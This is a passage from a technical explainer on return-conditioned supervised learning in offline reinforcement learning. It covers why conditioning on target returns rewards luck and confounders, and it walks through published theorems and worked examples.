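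$$\pi(\text{small gamble} \mid 1) = \tfrac{1}{3}\cdot\frac{1/2}{1/2} = \tfrac{1}{3}, \qquad \pi(\text{safe} \mid 1) = \tfrac{1}{3}\cdot\frac{1}{1/2} = \tfrac{2}{3}$$

With a target return of 1, the policy takes the small gamble a third of the time, so its average return is −2.5 × 1/3 + 1 × 2/3 = −0.17. If the operator raises the target to the top prize, the policy always takes the long shot, because no other action has ever paid that much. The long shot is the worst action, with an average return of −5. With a target of −6, the policy takes the small gamble every time and averages −2.5, which is above the target.

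So −0.17 is the best that any target can achieve here. This improves on the behaviour policy's average of −2.17, which may be why the method can appear to work. But no target singles out the safe action, because the only payoff it gives is one that the small gamble can also give.

More data doesn't change this. In 300 plays, about 50 small gambles and 100 safe actions return 1. In three million plays, the numbers are about 500,000 and a million. The ratio is still one to two, and a bigger log or a bigger network only lets the policy learn it more precisely. On a larger problem, Paster and colleagues found that a return-conditioned agent did no better with 5 million frames of game play than with 250,000. A value-based method can recover from errors caused by a small sample, because its estimate of each action's average return improves with more plays, but RCSL would still fail in this game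 with infinite data.

Half of the small gambles in the log ended at −6, and the network trained on those too, but under the label −6. When it receives the label 1, it reproduces the actions logged with that label, and every small gamble with that label won.

Having the policy take its most probable action instead of sampling one avoids the problem only for some datasets. Here, with a target of 1, the policy would take the safe action, which has probability two thirds against one third for the small gamble. But if the behaviour policy had taken the small gamble more than twice as often as the safe action, the small gamble would be the more common of the two among plays that returned 1, and the policy would choose it every time.

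### Favourable transitions

In a task with several steps, selecting trajectories by their return also selects what the environment did along the way. The same use of Bayes' rule shows by how much. For a state s′ that follows action a,

$$P(s' \mid s, a, R^*) = P(s' \mid s, a)\,\frac{P(R^* \mid s, a, s')}{P(R^* \mid s, a)}$$

Transitions that made the target more likely are more common among the selected trajectories than in the environment. With a target of 40, the fraction for a clear bridge is 1 / 0.25, so the probability of a clear bridge rises from 0.25 in the environment to 1 among the selected trajectories.

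Paster and colleagues describe the selected trajectories as having "unrealistic dynamics", meaning that no policy acting in the real environment would produce that set of trips. The gap between the selected trips and what a policy would actually experience widens with the number of chance events. If the centre road crossed three such bridges, independent of one another, all three would be clear on one trip in 64, but they would be clear on every trip in the selected group.

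Russo (2026) introduces notation for the distinction in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, which studies imitating only the actions from trajectories that met a yes-or-no criterion. He writes $d^+_{\pi}$ for how often each state occurs in the successful trajectories of the original policy π, and $d_{\pi^+}$ for how often each state occurs when the imitating policy π⁺ is run. He warns that confusing the two is a common source of error. They can differ because selecting successful trajectories also selects for "lucky draws" from the environment, which π⁺ cannot control. In a deterministic environment they are equal.

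Suppose the firm counts every trip with a return of at least 10 as a success. That covers 450 of the 500 trips. Of these, 150 went through the centre, 50 over a clear bridge and 100 over a jammed one. A policy that imitates the successes therefore takes the centre on one morning in three. The bridge was clear on one in three of the successful centre trips, but it will be clear on only one in four of the imitator's. The difference is small because the criterion is so lenient.

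With a target of 40, the driver takes the centre every day and meets a jam on three mornings out of four, though none of the trips she is imitating includes one. Decision Transformer also trained on the other trips, which do include jams. But after the first leg, its program raises the target for the rest of the trip to 50 points, and no trip in the log earned more than 20 from a jammed bridge. The numerator and denominator in the first formula are then both zero, so the data do not determine the action, and what the network does depends on how it generalises. The driver averages 17.5 points if it turns off at the jam and 10 if it queues, both less than the 20 she would have had on the ring road.

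When the luck comes from an opponent, the odds themselves may change. The bridge will still be clear one morning in four, but an opening that won half its games against beginners may win none against a strong player. Tang and Marques (2024), in *Adversarially Robust Decision Transformer*, note that a recorded trajectory may have reached its return because the adversary played badly. Their method replaces the observed return with the worst-case return over the opponent's play. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games via Sequence Modeling* (2025) objects that this label is accurate only if the transitions are deterministic, so in a game that also involves dice, chance in the environment would again distort the label.

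### Observing a result and asking for it

A logged return of 40 shows that the bridge was clear on that trip, but entering 40 as a target gives no information about the bridge. RCSL handles the two numbers in the same way. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues at DeepMind, 2021) traces a wider class of errors to this kind of confusion. It starts from a game in which a prize is equally likely to be in either of two boxes, and the other box contains a frog. An expert who knows which is which always opens the box with the prize. A model learns from records of the expert's choices and their results, without seeing what the expert knew.

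The model's predictions are correct when the expert plays. Before the expert moves, it gives each box probability one half. Once the expert has opened box 1, it predicts a prize with certainty, because the expert's choice reveals where the prize is. When the model plays instead, it picks a box at random, say box 1, and treats its own choice as evidence of where the prize is, as it did with the expert's. It again predicts a prize with certainty, but half the time it gets the frog.

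Causal theory has a notation for the difference. P(prize | a) is the probability of a prize given that someone was observed to choose box a. P(prize | do(a)) is the probability if someone sets the choice to a from outside, without the knowledge that normally leads to it. Writing θ for the position of the prize,

$$P(\text{prize} \mid a) = \sum_\theta P(\text{prize} \mid \theta, a)\,P(\theta \mid a) = 1, \qquad P(\text{prize} \mid \mathrm{do}(a)) = \sum_\theta P(\text{prize} \mid \theta, a)\,P(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

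The only change is that P(θ) replaces P(θ | a). Under this rule, an agent treats its own action as evidence about the action's effects, but not about facts that were already settled. Applying the rule requires knowing what causes what. If a stagehand put the prize into whichever box the player chose, the choice would determine the prize's position, and the player would be right to be certain that the chosen box held it.

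The error compounds over repeated choices. Ortega and colleagues simulated a slot machine with five arms. One arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows the best arm and pulls it on 60% of turns, and each of the others on 10%. If a model treats its own past pulls as the expert's, each pull of arm 3 multiplies the model's odds that arm 3 is the best by six. A loss divides those odds by only three, so a losing pull of arm 3 still doubles them.

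In the three printed runs of 20 pulls each, the model settled on a wrong arm twice. In one run, it pulled arm 3 on 19 of the 20 turns and won five times. When past pulls were treated as interventions, the model favoured the best arm by the end of all three runs. Three runs are only an illustration, but the arithmetic of the update leaves little doubt about the cause.

Ortega and colleagues briefly extend the argument to goals and returns. The return depends partly on the hidden facts, such as the state of the bridge. Choosing a target return is an action by the operator, so conditioning on it as if it were an observation introduces false information about those facts.

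The driver's case differs from the two boxes in a way that affects the remedy, because the drivers in the log chose their routes without knowing about the traffic. The route alone is therefore no evidence about the bridge, and averaging the returns for each route gives the right answer. RCSL is misled only because it conditions on the return, which depends on both route and traffic. But suppose the drivers had listened to the radio and taken the centre only when they heard that the bridge was clear, and the log did not record the broadcasts. Every recorded trip through the centre would then return 40, and both RCSL and the averages would mislead a new driver without a radio. Such hidden knowledge behind the recorded choices is a *confounder*, and it misleads any method that does not account for it.

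More records do not remove a confounder either. Ortega and colleagues stress that their problem would remain even in a dataset containing every possible sequence of events, and they leave learning from such a fixed dataset as an open problem. Their working solution needs an expert available during training to show what he would have done at each point the model reaches. If the observations reveal the hidden facts, conditioning and intervening give the same result, as they do for a driver who hears the broadcast herself.

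### Exponential rewards

A related mistake occurs in a part of the theory that uses no target return. Researchers in control have long tried to treat choosing actions as an inference problem, in which one assumes that things went well and infers what the agent must have done. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) gives the standard account, and *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) traces its use of exponentiated rewards to earlier work on optimal control. Levine adds to each step a binary variable that marks the step as "optimal" with probability exp(reward). A probability cannot exceed 1, so one first subtracts the largest possible reward from every reward, which does not change how the actions compare. The policy is then the probability of each action given that every step was optimal.

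Take a choice between two actions that are equally likely beforehand. Action A leads to 0 or 10 at even odds, for an average of 5. Action B always leads to 6. Conditioning on optimality weights each action by the average of its exponentiated rewards:

$$A:\ \tfrac{1}{2}\left(e^{0} + e^{10}\right) \approx 11{,}014 \qquad\qquad B:\ e^{6} \approx 403$$

A gets 11,014 / (11,014 + 403), or about 96% of the probability, although B has a higher average reward. If we exponentiate the average reward instead, A has a weight of $e^5$, or about 148, and gets about 27% of the probability.

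The order of the two operations makes the difference. The exponential of 10 is about 22,000 times the exponential of 0, so A's good outcome supplies nearly all of its weight and the bad one hardly counts. In the recursion that works backwards through several steps, the value of an action comes out as

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \log \mathbb{E}_{s'}\!\left[e^{V(s')}\right]$$

where the ordinary Bellman equation has the plain average of V(s′). For A this gives 9.3 instead of 5. Levine calls such values optimistic and the resulting behaviour risk-seeking: one very good possible outcome dominates the calculation, even if other outcomes are likely and terrible.

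This again selects lucky transitions, though less strictly. Conditional on A and on optimality, the probability that A gives a reward of 10 is more than 99.99%. Levine describes the calculation as letting the agent control the dynamics as well as its own actions, with a penalty for departing from the true probabilities. For A, the penalty for turning an even chance into near certainty is small compared with the 5 points that this adds to the average.

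The formal argument behind reward-conditioned policies has the same property, because it also weights targets by an exponential of the return. Drawing a target this way and then taking an action conditioned on it makes the overall probability of each action proportional to its share of the data times the average of its exponentiated returns. With Kumar and colleagues' scale parameter β set to 1, the probability of choosing A over B is again 96%.

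Levine's correction is to hold the dynamics fixed. One considers only those distributions over trajectories in which the environment follows its true transition probabilities and the policy alone is free to vary:

$$q(\tau) = p(s_1)\prod_t p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)\,\pi(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Among these, we look for the distribution closest to the one conditioned on optimality. The transition probabilities are now the same in both distributions and cancel, so we maximise the expected reward plus a bonus for varied actions. Solving this backwards from the last step restores the plain average of V(s′) to the recursion. A's value is 5 and B's is 6. The policy chooses actions in proportion to the exponentials of their values, so it chooses A with the 27% probability computed above.

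The corrected policy chooses A, the gamble, only because of the bonus for variety, which matters less as the rewards grow. The uncorrected policy instead favours A more as the rewards grow. If all the rewards are multiplied by ten, the corrected policy chooses A about once in 22,000 choices, while the uncorrected policy chooses it practically every time. If the rewards are divided by ten, the corrected policy chooses A 47.5% of the time and the uncorrected policy 50.5%, a difference that would be hard to notice in an experiment.

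## When return-conditioning is guaranteed to work

Two theorems from 2022 help explain why Decision Transformer scored well on walking robots, while a driver who asks for 40 points does worse on average than one who asks for 20. Paster, McIlraith and Ba describe the goals that a conditioned policy can reach every time. Brandfonbrener et al. prove a limit on how far the policy's average return can fall short of the target.

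### Goals that reveal nothing about chance

Paster and colleagues allow any label that can be computed from a whole trajectory, such as its return, its final state, or whether it met some criterion. They call a goal *consistently achievable* if the policy conditioned on it reaches it on every run. Write I(τ) for the label of trajectory τ and z for the goal. Their Theorem 2.1 assumes unlimited data, a perfect fit, and a goal that occurs in the data. Under these assumptions, z is consistently achievable if and only if, at every step,

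$$P(s_t \mid s_0, a_0, \dots, a_{t-1}) = P(s_t \mid s_0, a_0, \dots, a_{t-1},\, I(\tau) = z)$$

The left side is the probability of the next state in the training data, given everything that has happened so far. The right side is the same probability, but also conditioned on the trajectory later reaching the goal. If the two are equal, knowing that the trajectory reached the goal gives no further information about the next state.

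A return of 40 fails this test because it is possible only when the bridge is clear. The label "went through the centre" passes because knowing the route doesn't help predict the traffic. In a deterministic environment, every goal passes because the history already determines the next state.

The "if" half follows from writing the probability of a trajectory as a product of action probabilities and transition probabilities. The conditioned policy has the same action probabilities as the recorded trajectories that reached z. By the condition, the transition probabilities in those trajectories are the same as the environment's. The probability that the policy produces a given trajectory therefore matches its frequency among the recorded trajectories that reached z, so the policy always reaches z.

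The "only if" half is too strong, and the drivers' log provides a counterexample. If the goal is a return of at least 10, the lenient success criterion from the last section, the conditioned policy never queues at a jam, so it reaches the goal every time. But selecting trips by this criterion raises the share of clear bridges among centre trips from a quarter to a third, so the equation fails. The goal is linked to the traffic only because some drivers queued at jams, a mistake the conditioned policy doesn't repeat. The published proof shows that conditioning changes nothing in the trained policy's own trajectories, then applies this to the recorded data without further argument.

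Reaching a goal every time requires that chance never put the goal out of reach after any action the policy may take. This condition is weaker than the equation. For example, a jam rules out 40 points but not 10. The "if" half is still useful because it identifies labels that are safe to condition on.

### Remembering the whole episode

An earlier version of the theorem applied to policies that see only the current state. Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues disproved it in *Dichotomy of Control* (2022) with a two-step deterministic environment. At each step the agent picks 0 or 1, and its first choice does not affect the state it reaches next. The data contain the sequences 00, 01, 10 and 11 equally often. The label is "same" for 00 and 11 and "different" for 01 and 10.

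Among the trajectories labelled "same", each action is equally common at each step. A policy without memory therefore picks its second action at random and produces a "different" sequence half the time, whereas a policy with memory can repeat its first action and always succeeds. Paster and colleagues acknowledged the error, and their corrected theorem requires both the policy and the test to condition on the whole history, as in the equation above. They add that memoryless policies worked well in their experiments.

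Yang and colleagues also prove a weaker guarantee for memoryless policies. It applies when the current state and action determine the odds of each reward and next state, and knowing the label doesn't change those odds. The policy's average return then equals the average return of the recorded trajectories with that label. If each 1 in the example earns a point, the trajectories labeled "same" return 0 or 2 and the memoryless policy returns 0, 1 or 2, but both average 1.

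Decision Transformer takes only the last K steps as input, so it meets the corrected theorem's memory requirement only when the whole episode fits in its context window.

### A limit on the shortfall

Most real tasks involve some chance, so it is useful to know how much RCSL can tolerate. Theorem 1 of Brandfonbrener and colleagues uses the following quantities.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| H | number of steps in an episode; each reward is between 0 and 1, so no return exceeds H |
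| f(s) | target return in state s |
| J(π_f) | expected return of the policy conditioned on that target |
| α | return coverage: from every starting state, at least this share of recorded trajectories had exactly the target return |
| ε | for every state and action, the largest allowed probability that the reward or next state differs from the usual one |

The target must also be consistent, which means that it falls by each reward received, as it does in Decision Transformer. Then

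$$\mathbb{E}[f(s_1)] - J(\pi_f) \;\le\; \epsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + 2\right)H^2$$

The proof starts from an imaginary deterministic copy of the environment, where each action always has its usual result. In this copy, the conditioned policy never chooses a sequence of actions that misses the target return. This is because the probability of choosing a sequence is the product of the Bayes formulas for its steps. Each step's numerator cancels the next step's denominator, and the product is zero for any sequence that misses the target.

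The proof then accounts for the unusual results. Those in the training data can mislead the policy, and each step adds at most ε(1/α + 1) to the probability that the policy chooses a sequence of actions that would miss the target in the copy. Those that occur while the policy acts affect at most a fraction εH of episodes. In both cases, a miss lowers the return by at most H points, so adding the two losses, H · Hε(1/α + 1) and H · εH, gives the limit.

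Return coverage matters because the policy learns its behaviour for a given target from the trajectories that hit it. When few trajectories hit the target, lucky ones can make up a large share of those that do. In a 10-step episode where 0.1% of steps have unusual results, the policy can fall short by at most 1.2 points out of a possible 10 if a tenth of the recorded trajectories hit the target. If only a hundredth do, the limit rises to 10.2 points, which guarantees nothing because it exceeds the whole range.

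In a fully deterministic environment, ε is zero, and the conditioned policy achieves any target return that the data cover. If the target is the best attainable return from each starting state, the policy is optimal. The starting state can be random because the agent sees it before acting.

This covers the driver who hears the radio report at the depot, if the log includes the reports. The operator must ask for 40 points on clear mornings and 20 on jammed ones. If the bridge was clear on a quarter of the ring-road mornings too, 50 of the 125 clear mornings in the log returned 40, and 225 of the 375 jammed mornings returned 20. Return coverage is therefore 0.4, and the driver earns the best possible average of 25. Without the radio, the bridge departs from its usual jammed state on one centre trip in four, so ε is a quarter, which is far too large for the theorem to be useful.

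The operator also has to know the right target, which in this example is the best return on each kind of morning. Those returns are the value function, which RCSL was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Small amounts of luck and rare targets

Brandfonbrener and colleagues use three one-step examples to show that their limit cannot be improved by more than a constant factor. The last section introduced two of them. Here are all three with ε set to 1% and a target return of 1.

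| Actions and how often the data contain them | Return coverage | Theorem's limit | Actual shortfall from target | Loss against the best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One action, which pays 1 on 1% of tries | 0.01 | 1.02 | 0.99 | 0 |
| A sure 0.99, or 1 on 1% of tries; equally often | 0.005 | 2.02 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| A good action that pays 1 on 99% of tries, taken 1% of the time; a bad one that pays 1 on 1% of tries, taken 99% of the time | 0.0198 | 0.525 | 0.50 | 0.49 |

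The first row has only one action, so the policy can't choose wrongly. It shows only that a policy can't reliably produce a particular return when chance decides the return. As the last section showed, a target of 0.99 would fix the second case, but no target fixes the third, where the policy chooses the good action at most half the time.

Yang and colleagues simulated the third case with 1,000 recorded choices, varying the good action's share from 10% to 50%. At every share, RCSL favored neither action, and neither did cloning only the choices that gave a reward of 1.

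All three environments behave as usual 99% of the time. The limit is large because of the ratio ε/α, which is how often unusual results occur divided by how often the data contain the target. A 1% chance of an unusual result does little harm if half the recorded trajectories hit the target, but it can do great harm if only 1% of them did, because luck may then account for most of the hits. Operators usually ask for returns near the highest in the data, where coverage tends to be lowest.

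### Good returns that are too rare to learn from

Low return coverage can also be a problem in deterministic environments. Because the training data are finite, the network only approximates the conditioned policy. In a second theorem, Brandfonbrener and colleagues show that the resulting loss in return is at most proportional to 1/α, where α now applies to every state, not only the starting ones. The bound is inversely proportional to the fourth root of the number of recorded trajectories, so halving it takes 16 times as much data. If α is tiny, the amount of data needed can be impossibly large.

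They construct a deterministic four-state example where this happens. The first choice leads to a good branch or a bad one. On the good branch, the right action earns 1 point at each step, but the behaviour policy takes it only 10% of the time. On the bad branch, the right action earns half a point, and the behaviour policy takes it half the time. Once the behaviour policy takes the wrong action, it earns nothing more.

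On the good branch, a return of $k$ points requires $k$ right actions in a row, which has probability $0.1^k$. On the bad branch it requires $2k$, but the probability is higher, at $0.25^k$. With a target of 5 points, the conditioned policy is therefore about 98 times as likely to take the bad branch as the good one. Only a target above $H/2$ rules out the bad branch, where the return can't exceed $H/2$. At most one recorded trajectory in $10^{H/2}$ has such a high return, so for an episode of 20 steps the log would need about ten billion trajectories to contain one.

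Dynamic programming needs far fewer trajectories. About one trajectory in 20 takes the good branch and then the right action at least once. These trajectories show that the action earns 1 point and can be repeated. The Bellman equation then gives the value of repeating it to the end, even though no recorded trajectory did so.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested the effect in a simulator where an agent moves a point around a plane towards a central goal region. They recorded 100 trajectories of 400 steps each from a random walk that drifted to the top right, and scored each step with three reward functions. The "dense" reward was 1 inside the goal region and decreased gradually with distance from it. The "sparse" reward was 1 inside the region and 0 elsewhere. The "ring of fire" reward was 1 inside the region and −1 in a ring around it.

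The return-conditioned methods, Decision Transformer and the small network of RvS, did well with the dense reward, though not as well as IQL, a stable value-based method. They struggled with the sparse reward, and with the ring of fire they never learned to achieve positive returns. The ring is larger than the goal region, so a random walk that reaches the goal usually spends more time in the ring and ends up with a negative return. Its label is then lower than that of a walk that never came near the goal. Movement in the simulator was deterministic throughout, so luck does not explain these failures. Each result comes from three training runs, but the change in rewards isolates the cause well.

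### Joining parts of different trajectories

A log can also contain every piece of an excellent trajectory without containing the whole trajectory. Suppose one driver takes the fastest route from the depot to the station and then gets lost, while another gets lost on the way to the station and then takes the fastest route to the customer. Combining the good leg of each trip, which researchers call *stitching*, would give a better trip than either driver made.

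*Free from Bellman Completeness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) gives a small deterministic example in which RCSL cannot do the same. The agent chooses twice in a row, and each time action 1 earns nothing and action 2 earns 1 point. The log contains two trajectories.

| Trajectory | First choice | Second choice | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | action 1 | action 2 | 1 |
| B | action 2 | action 1 | 1 |

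The best possible return is 2, from taking action 2 twice. The log contains both actions at both steps, so dynamic programming finds this solution. The two trajectories start in the same state with the same return of 1 but take different actions, so the RCSL network learns to choose each action half the time.

If the operator asks for a return of 2, the result depends on how the network handles a target it was not trained on. Zhou and colleagues assume that it mixes the behaviours it learned in the same state. Under this assumption, it takes action 1 in half its runs, which makes a return of 2 impossible. A real network might extrapolate differently, but every example from the starting state has a return of 1, so the network cannot learn from this log which first action goes with a higher return.

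Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested extrapolation directly, in the same simulated plane with a wall added. In an easy dataset, some trajectories went up from the start, and others went from the left side to the goal. The small RvS network combined the two kinds of trajectory almost as well as the value-based methods did. Decision Transformer failed completely because it also took its earlier positions as input, and no recorded trajectory that began at the start had reached the goal. Using this history was a handicap here, although it protects a policy in Yang and colleagues' example.

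A harder dataset added many trajectories that left the start in the wrong direction. RvS failed on this dataset too, which suggests that on the easy data it had followed the most common behaviour until it reached a state where the target return was informative.

Zhou and colleagues propose creating joined trajectories before training. Their program learns a model of the environment and a copy of the behaviour policy, simulates new trajectories, and keeps only those whose predicted return is higher than any in the data. It then trains a return-conditioned policy on those. In a maze where the best recorded return was 71.8, this policy averaged 91.5, compared with 57.2 for Decision Transformer. CQL averaged only 34.8, with large differences between its four runs, so a value-based method that can join trajectories in principle may not do so in practice.

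Zhou and colleagues leave stochastic environments as an open problem. Their filter would reintroduce the original failure in those environments, because it keeps only simulated trajectories with exceptional returns, and these returns can also come from luck.

### What dynamic programming needs instead

In the analysis of value-based methods that Brandfonbrener and colleagues use for comparison, the data need only cover the states and actions that an optimal policy would visit, and this coverage can come from many different trajectories. Value-based methods do not require a deterministic environment, a well-chosen target or any recorded trajectory with a high return.

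The main additional requirement is *Bellman completeness*, which means that whenever the network can represent a value function, it can also represent the result of applying the Bellman equation to it. This matters because the training target for one value estimate is computed from another through that equation. Using a bigger network does not guarantee completeness, because it can represent more functions and the condition has to hold for all of them. RCSL needs only a network that can represent the conditioned policy, as in ordinary supervised learning.

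Zhou and colleagues construct a family of deterministic problems in which this difference is large. Two hidden units can represent the correct Q function, but the rewards zigzag from one state to the next. If Q-learning starts from estimates of zero, its first update has to reproduce the rewards themselves, which takes a number of units that grows in proportion to the number of states. A return-conditioned network needs only 16 units regardless of the number of states.

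In simulations with up to 483 states, the 16-unit network always achieved the best possible return. Q-learning never did better than a policy that always takes the same action, even with 640 units in the largest problem. The comparison favours RCSL because an optimal policy produced three quarters of the data and the operator supplied the exact best return as the target. The result still shows that RCSL can succeed where a value-based method has trouble with its own training targets.

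Brandfonbrener and colleagues also argue for RCSL on practical grounds, because it is simple to implement and debug and avoids the instability that often affects value-based training with neural networks. They call it an excellent choice for tasks that meet its requirements, such as nearly deterministic ones with good data, but consider it unlikely to be a general solution.

Their benchmark results fit this judgement. The value-based methods did better on most of the D4RL datasets they tried, especially in mazes where success required joining trajectories. On 25 human demonstrations of a pen-handling task, Decision Transformer beat both value-based methods. TD3+BC, one of the two, was highly unstable there. With 5,000 expert trajectories of the same task, the value-based methods recovered.

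## Success labels, thresholds and the size of the improvement

The 2022 theorems compare a conditioned policy with its target return or with the best possible policy. Russo compares it with the behaviour policy, and his result qualifies the claim that conditioning on good outcomes rewards luck. If only success or failure matters, a policy that exactly imitates the successful trajectories succeeds at least as often as the behaviour policy, however random the environment is.

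### Success as the objective

Success conditioning uses the same Bayes formula as before, with success in place of the target return:

$$\pi^+(a \mid s) = \mu(a \mid s)\,\frac{Q(s,a)}{V(s)}$$

Q(s, a) is now the probability that the behaviour policy μ succeeds after taking action a in state s, and V(s) is its overall probability of success from s. If a success earns 1 point and a failure earns 0, these probabilities are also expected returns. The formula still has no term for how badly an action fails, but this no longer matters because all failures are equally bad. Luck still produces some of the successes, but an action that needs luck to succeed, and gets it one time in four, adds a success to the data on only a quarter of its tries.

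The parcel of medicine is useless after 25 minutes, and only the 50 trips over a clear bridge were fast enough. A driver who imitates those trips goes through the centre every morning, which raises her success rate from 10% in the log to 25%, the best she can do without a radio. With the same data, she takes the same route when the operator asks for 40 points, but there it lowered her average return. The route helps in one case and hurts in the other because the first objective is success rate and the second is average return.

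The proof begins with a single decision. Because the new policy weights each action by its success probability, its average success probability at that decision is

$$\sum_a \pi^+(a \mid s)\,Q(s,a) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mu}[Q(s,a)^2]}{\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mu}[Q(s,a)]} \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mu}[Q(s,a)] = V(s)$$

The inequality holds because the average of the squares is never less than the square of the average. An agent that follows the new policy for one decision and then returns to the old one therefore does at least as well as before. The same argument applies to each later decision, so following the new policy for the whole episode also does at least as well as following the old one.

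Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, extend the result to rewards between 0 and 1 that can arrive at any step, using expected returns in place of success probabilities. They also point out that an older algorithm, reward-weighted regression, makes the same update. It trains a policy to imitate recorded actions, weighting each action in proportion to its return. According to Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2021), in *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum*, researchers already knew that this algorithm improves a policy steadily under certain circumstances. Russo's main addition is a formula for the size of the improvement.

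### Action-influence

The size depends on how much the choice of action matters. Russo defines the *action-influence* of a state as the variance of Q over the behaviour policy's actions, divided by the square of their average:

$$\mathcal{I}(s) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}_{a\sim\mu}[Q(s,a)]}{V(s)^2}$$

Action-influence is zero if the behaviour policy always takes the same action, or if all its actions succeed equally often. Russo proves that, at every state,

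$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi^+}[Q(s,a)] - V(s)}{V(s)} \;=\; \sum_a \frac{\big(\pi^+(a \mid s)-\mu(a \mid s)\big)^2}{\mu(a \mid s)} \;=\; \mathcal{I}(s)$$

The left side is the relative improvement from changing one decision. The middle is the chi-squared divergence, which measures how far the new policy's action probabilities have moved from the old ones. In the medicine example, the success rate rises from 10% to 25%, a relative improvement of 1.5. The centre's share rises from 0.4 to 1 and the ring road's falls from 0.6 to 0, so the divergence is 0.36/0.4 + 0.36/0.6 = 1.5. The action-influence is 0.015/0.01, which is also 1.5.

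Russo's two-armed slot machine shows what happens when action-influence is low. One arm succeeds with probability 0.495 and the other with probability 0.505. The behaviour policy pulls each half the time, so its success rate is 0.5. The first arm produces 49.5% of the successes and the second 50.5%, so the imitating policy pulls them in those proportions. Its success rate is 0.495² + 0.505² = 0.50005. The action-influence is 0.0001, and the imitating policy closes 1% of the gap between the behaviour policy's success rate and the better arm's. Comparing the arms directly, with 50,000 pulls of each, would show a difference of about three standard errors, and one could then choose the second arm every time.

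Here the method fails by hardly changing the policy. Russo contrasts this with reinforcement learning methods that change a policy too much and lead it into situations where it performs badly.

In one of Brandfonbrener and colleagues' examples, the good action made up only 1% of the data, and the conditioned policy succeeded half the time when 99% was possible. But the behaviour policy succeeded only about 2% of the time, so conditioning still raised the success rate about 25-fold.

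In a task with several decisions, the total improvement in the success rate is

$$\sum_s d_{\pi^+}(s)\,V(s)\,\mathcal{I}(s)$$

where $d_{\pi^+}(s)$ is how often the imitating policy visits state s. Suppose that the firm again counts every trip with a return of at least 10 as a success, which 90% of the logged trips achieved. The choice at the depot contributes 1 × 0.9 × 0.0185, or 1.7 percentage points. The imitating driver is at a jammed bridge on a quarter of mornings, the drivers in the log succeeded from there two times in three, and the action-influence is 0.5 because queueing always fails. That choice contributes 0.25 × 0.667 × 0.5, or 8.3 points, and the success rate rises to 100%. Clear bridges are more common among the successful trips through the centre than on the road itself, but this doesn't undo the improvement.

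Russo suggests using the identity to forecast the improvement, with a large divergence predicting a large improvement. Measuring the new policy's success rate requires new trials, which can be expensive. Computing the divergence requires only the two policies' full action probabilities at the states in a held-out set of successful trajectories. However, the identity holds for the exact policy π⁺, and a badly fitted network can differ greatly from the behaviour policy without improving on it. Russo leaves open how well the forecast works in realistic training.

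### A limit set by the data

TRPO and PPO, the policy-search algorithms that Kumar and colleagues used as baselines, look for a better policy close to the current one. TRPO does this with a *trust region*, a limit on how far the policy may move in one update. Success conditioning turns out to solve a problem of this kind exactly, although the training procedure contains no explicit limit:

$$\max_\pi\; L(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_s d^+_\mu(s)\,\chi^2\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\mu(\cdot \mid s)\big) \;\le\; \sum_s d^+_\mu(s)\,\mathcal{I}(s)$$

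L(π) estimates the improvement by adding up the average advantage of π's actions over the states that μ visits, ignoring that π may visit different ones. The weights $d^+_\mu(s)$ count how often each state occurs in the successful trajectories. The action-influence in the data determines the size of the trust region, whereas in TRPO the user chooses it.

The chi-squared divergence divides each squared change by the action's original probability, so raising the probability of a rare action increases the divergence sharply. Dropping an action adds only its original probability. TRPO uses a form of the Kullback–Leibler divergence that has the opposite effect, since it becomes infinite if the new policy drops any action the old one took. Mirror-descent policy optimisation reverses the two policies in that divergence, so it also penalises raising the probability of rare actions, though less severely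 than chi-squared does. If the behaviour policy takes an action once in 10,000 decisions, a divergence limit of 1 lets the new policy take it up to about 16% of the time under the reversed divergence and about 1% under chi-squared.

This caution is easier to see in the Bayes formula. Q cannot exceed 1, so success conditioning multiplies an action's probability by at most 1/V. If the behaviour policy succeeds half the time, no action's probability can more than double. An action that never occurs in the data keeps a probability of zero, which Brun and Sun consider a form of stability.

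### Turning returns into successes

Most returns are not simply successes or failures. Russo converts them to success labels using what he calls a *faithful* reduction, which keeps the guarantee. The reduction rescales returns to run from 0 to 1, then labels each trajectory a success with probability equal to its rescaled return. A trajectory with a rescaled return of 0.8 has an 80% chance of being labeled a success, and the label stays fixed once drawn. A policy's success rate then equals its average rescaled return, so improving one improves the other.

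In Paster and colleagues' gambling environment, let the long shot pay 5 or −15, the small gamble 1 or −6, and the safe action 1. Rescaling means adding 15 and dividing by 20. The long shot then succeeds half the time, the small gamble 62.5% of the time and the safe action 80% of the time. The behaviour policy takes all three equally often, so the imitating policy takes them in proportion to those success rates. Its average payoff is

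$$0.260\times(-5) + 0.325\times(-2.5) + 0.416\times 1 \approx -1.69$$

up from −2.17. The guarantee holds, but the improvement is small, and the policy still gambles on 58% of its plays. It would be smaller still if the scale had to include a worse loss. If some other part of the log contained a payoff of −100, and the operator rescaled everything from there, the average would rise only to −2.10. All three actions would then have high and nearly equal success rates, as in the two-armed example.

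In practice, people usually define success more simply, such as a return above some threshold. Cloning the top 10% of trajectories is a version of this, and conditioning on an exact return also treats some trajectories as successes and the rest as failures. Russo calls such criteria *proxy rewards* because they stand in for the objective. His guarantee still applies to the proxy, so the policy will meet the criterion at least as often as before, but it may do worse on the objective.

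His Proposition 7.1 gives the exact relation. Writing $\tilde{Q}$ for the probability of meeting the proxy criterion and $\tilde{\mathcal{I}}$ for the corresponding action-influence, the improvement in the real objective from one decision satisfies

$$\frac{\text{improvement with the proxy}}{\text{improvement with the faithful label}} = \sqrt{\frac{\tilde{\mathcal{I}}(s)}{\mathcal{I}(s)}}\;\cdot\;\mathrm{Corr}_{a\sim\mu}\big(Q(s,a),\,\tilde{Q}(s,a)\big)$$

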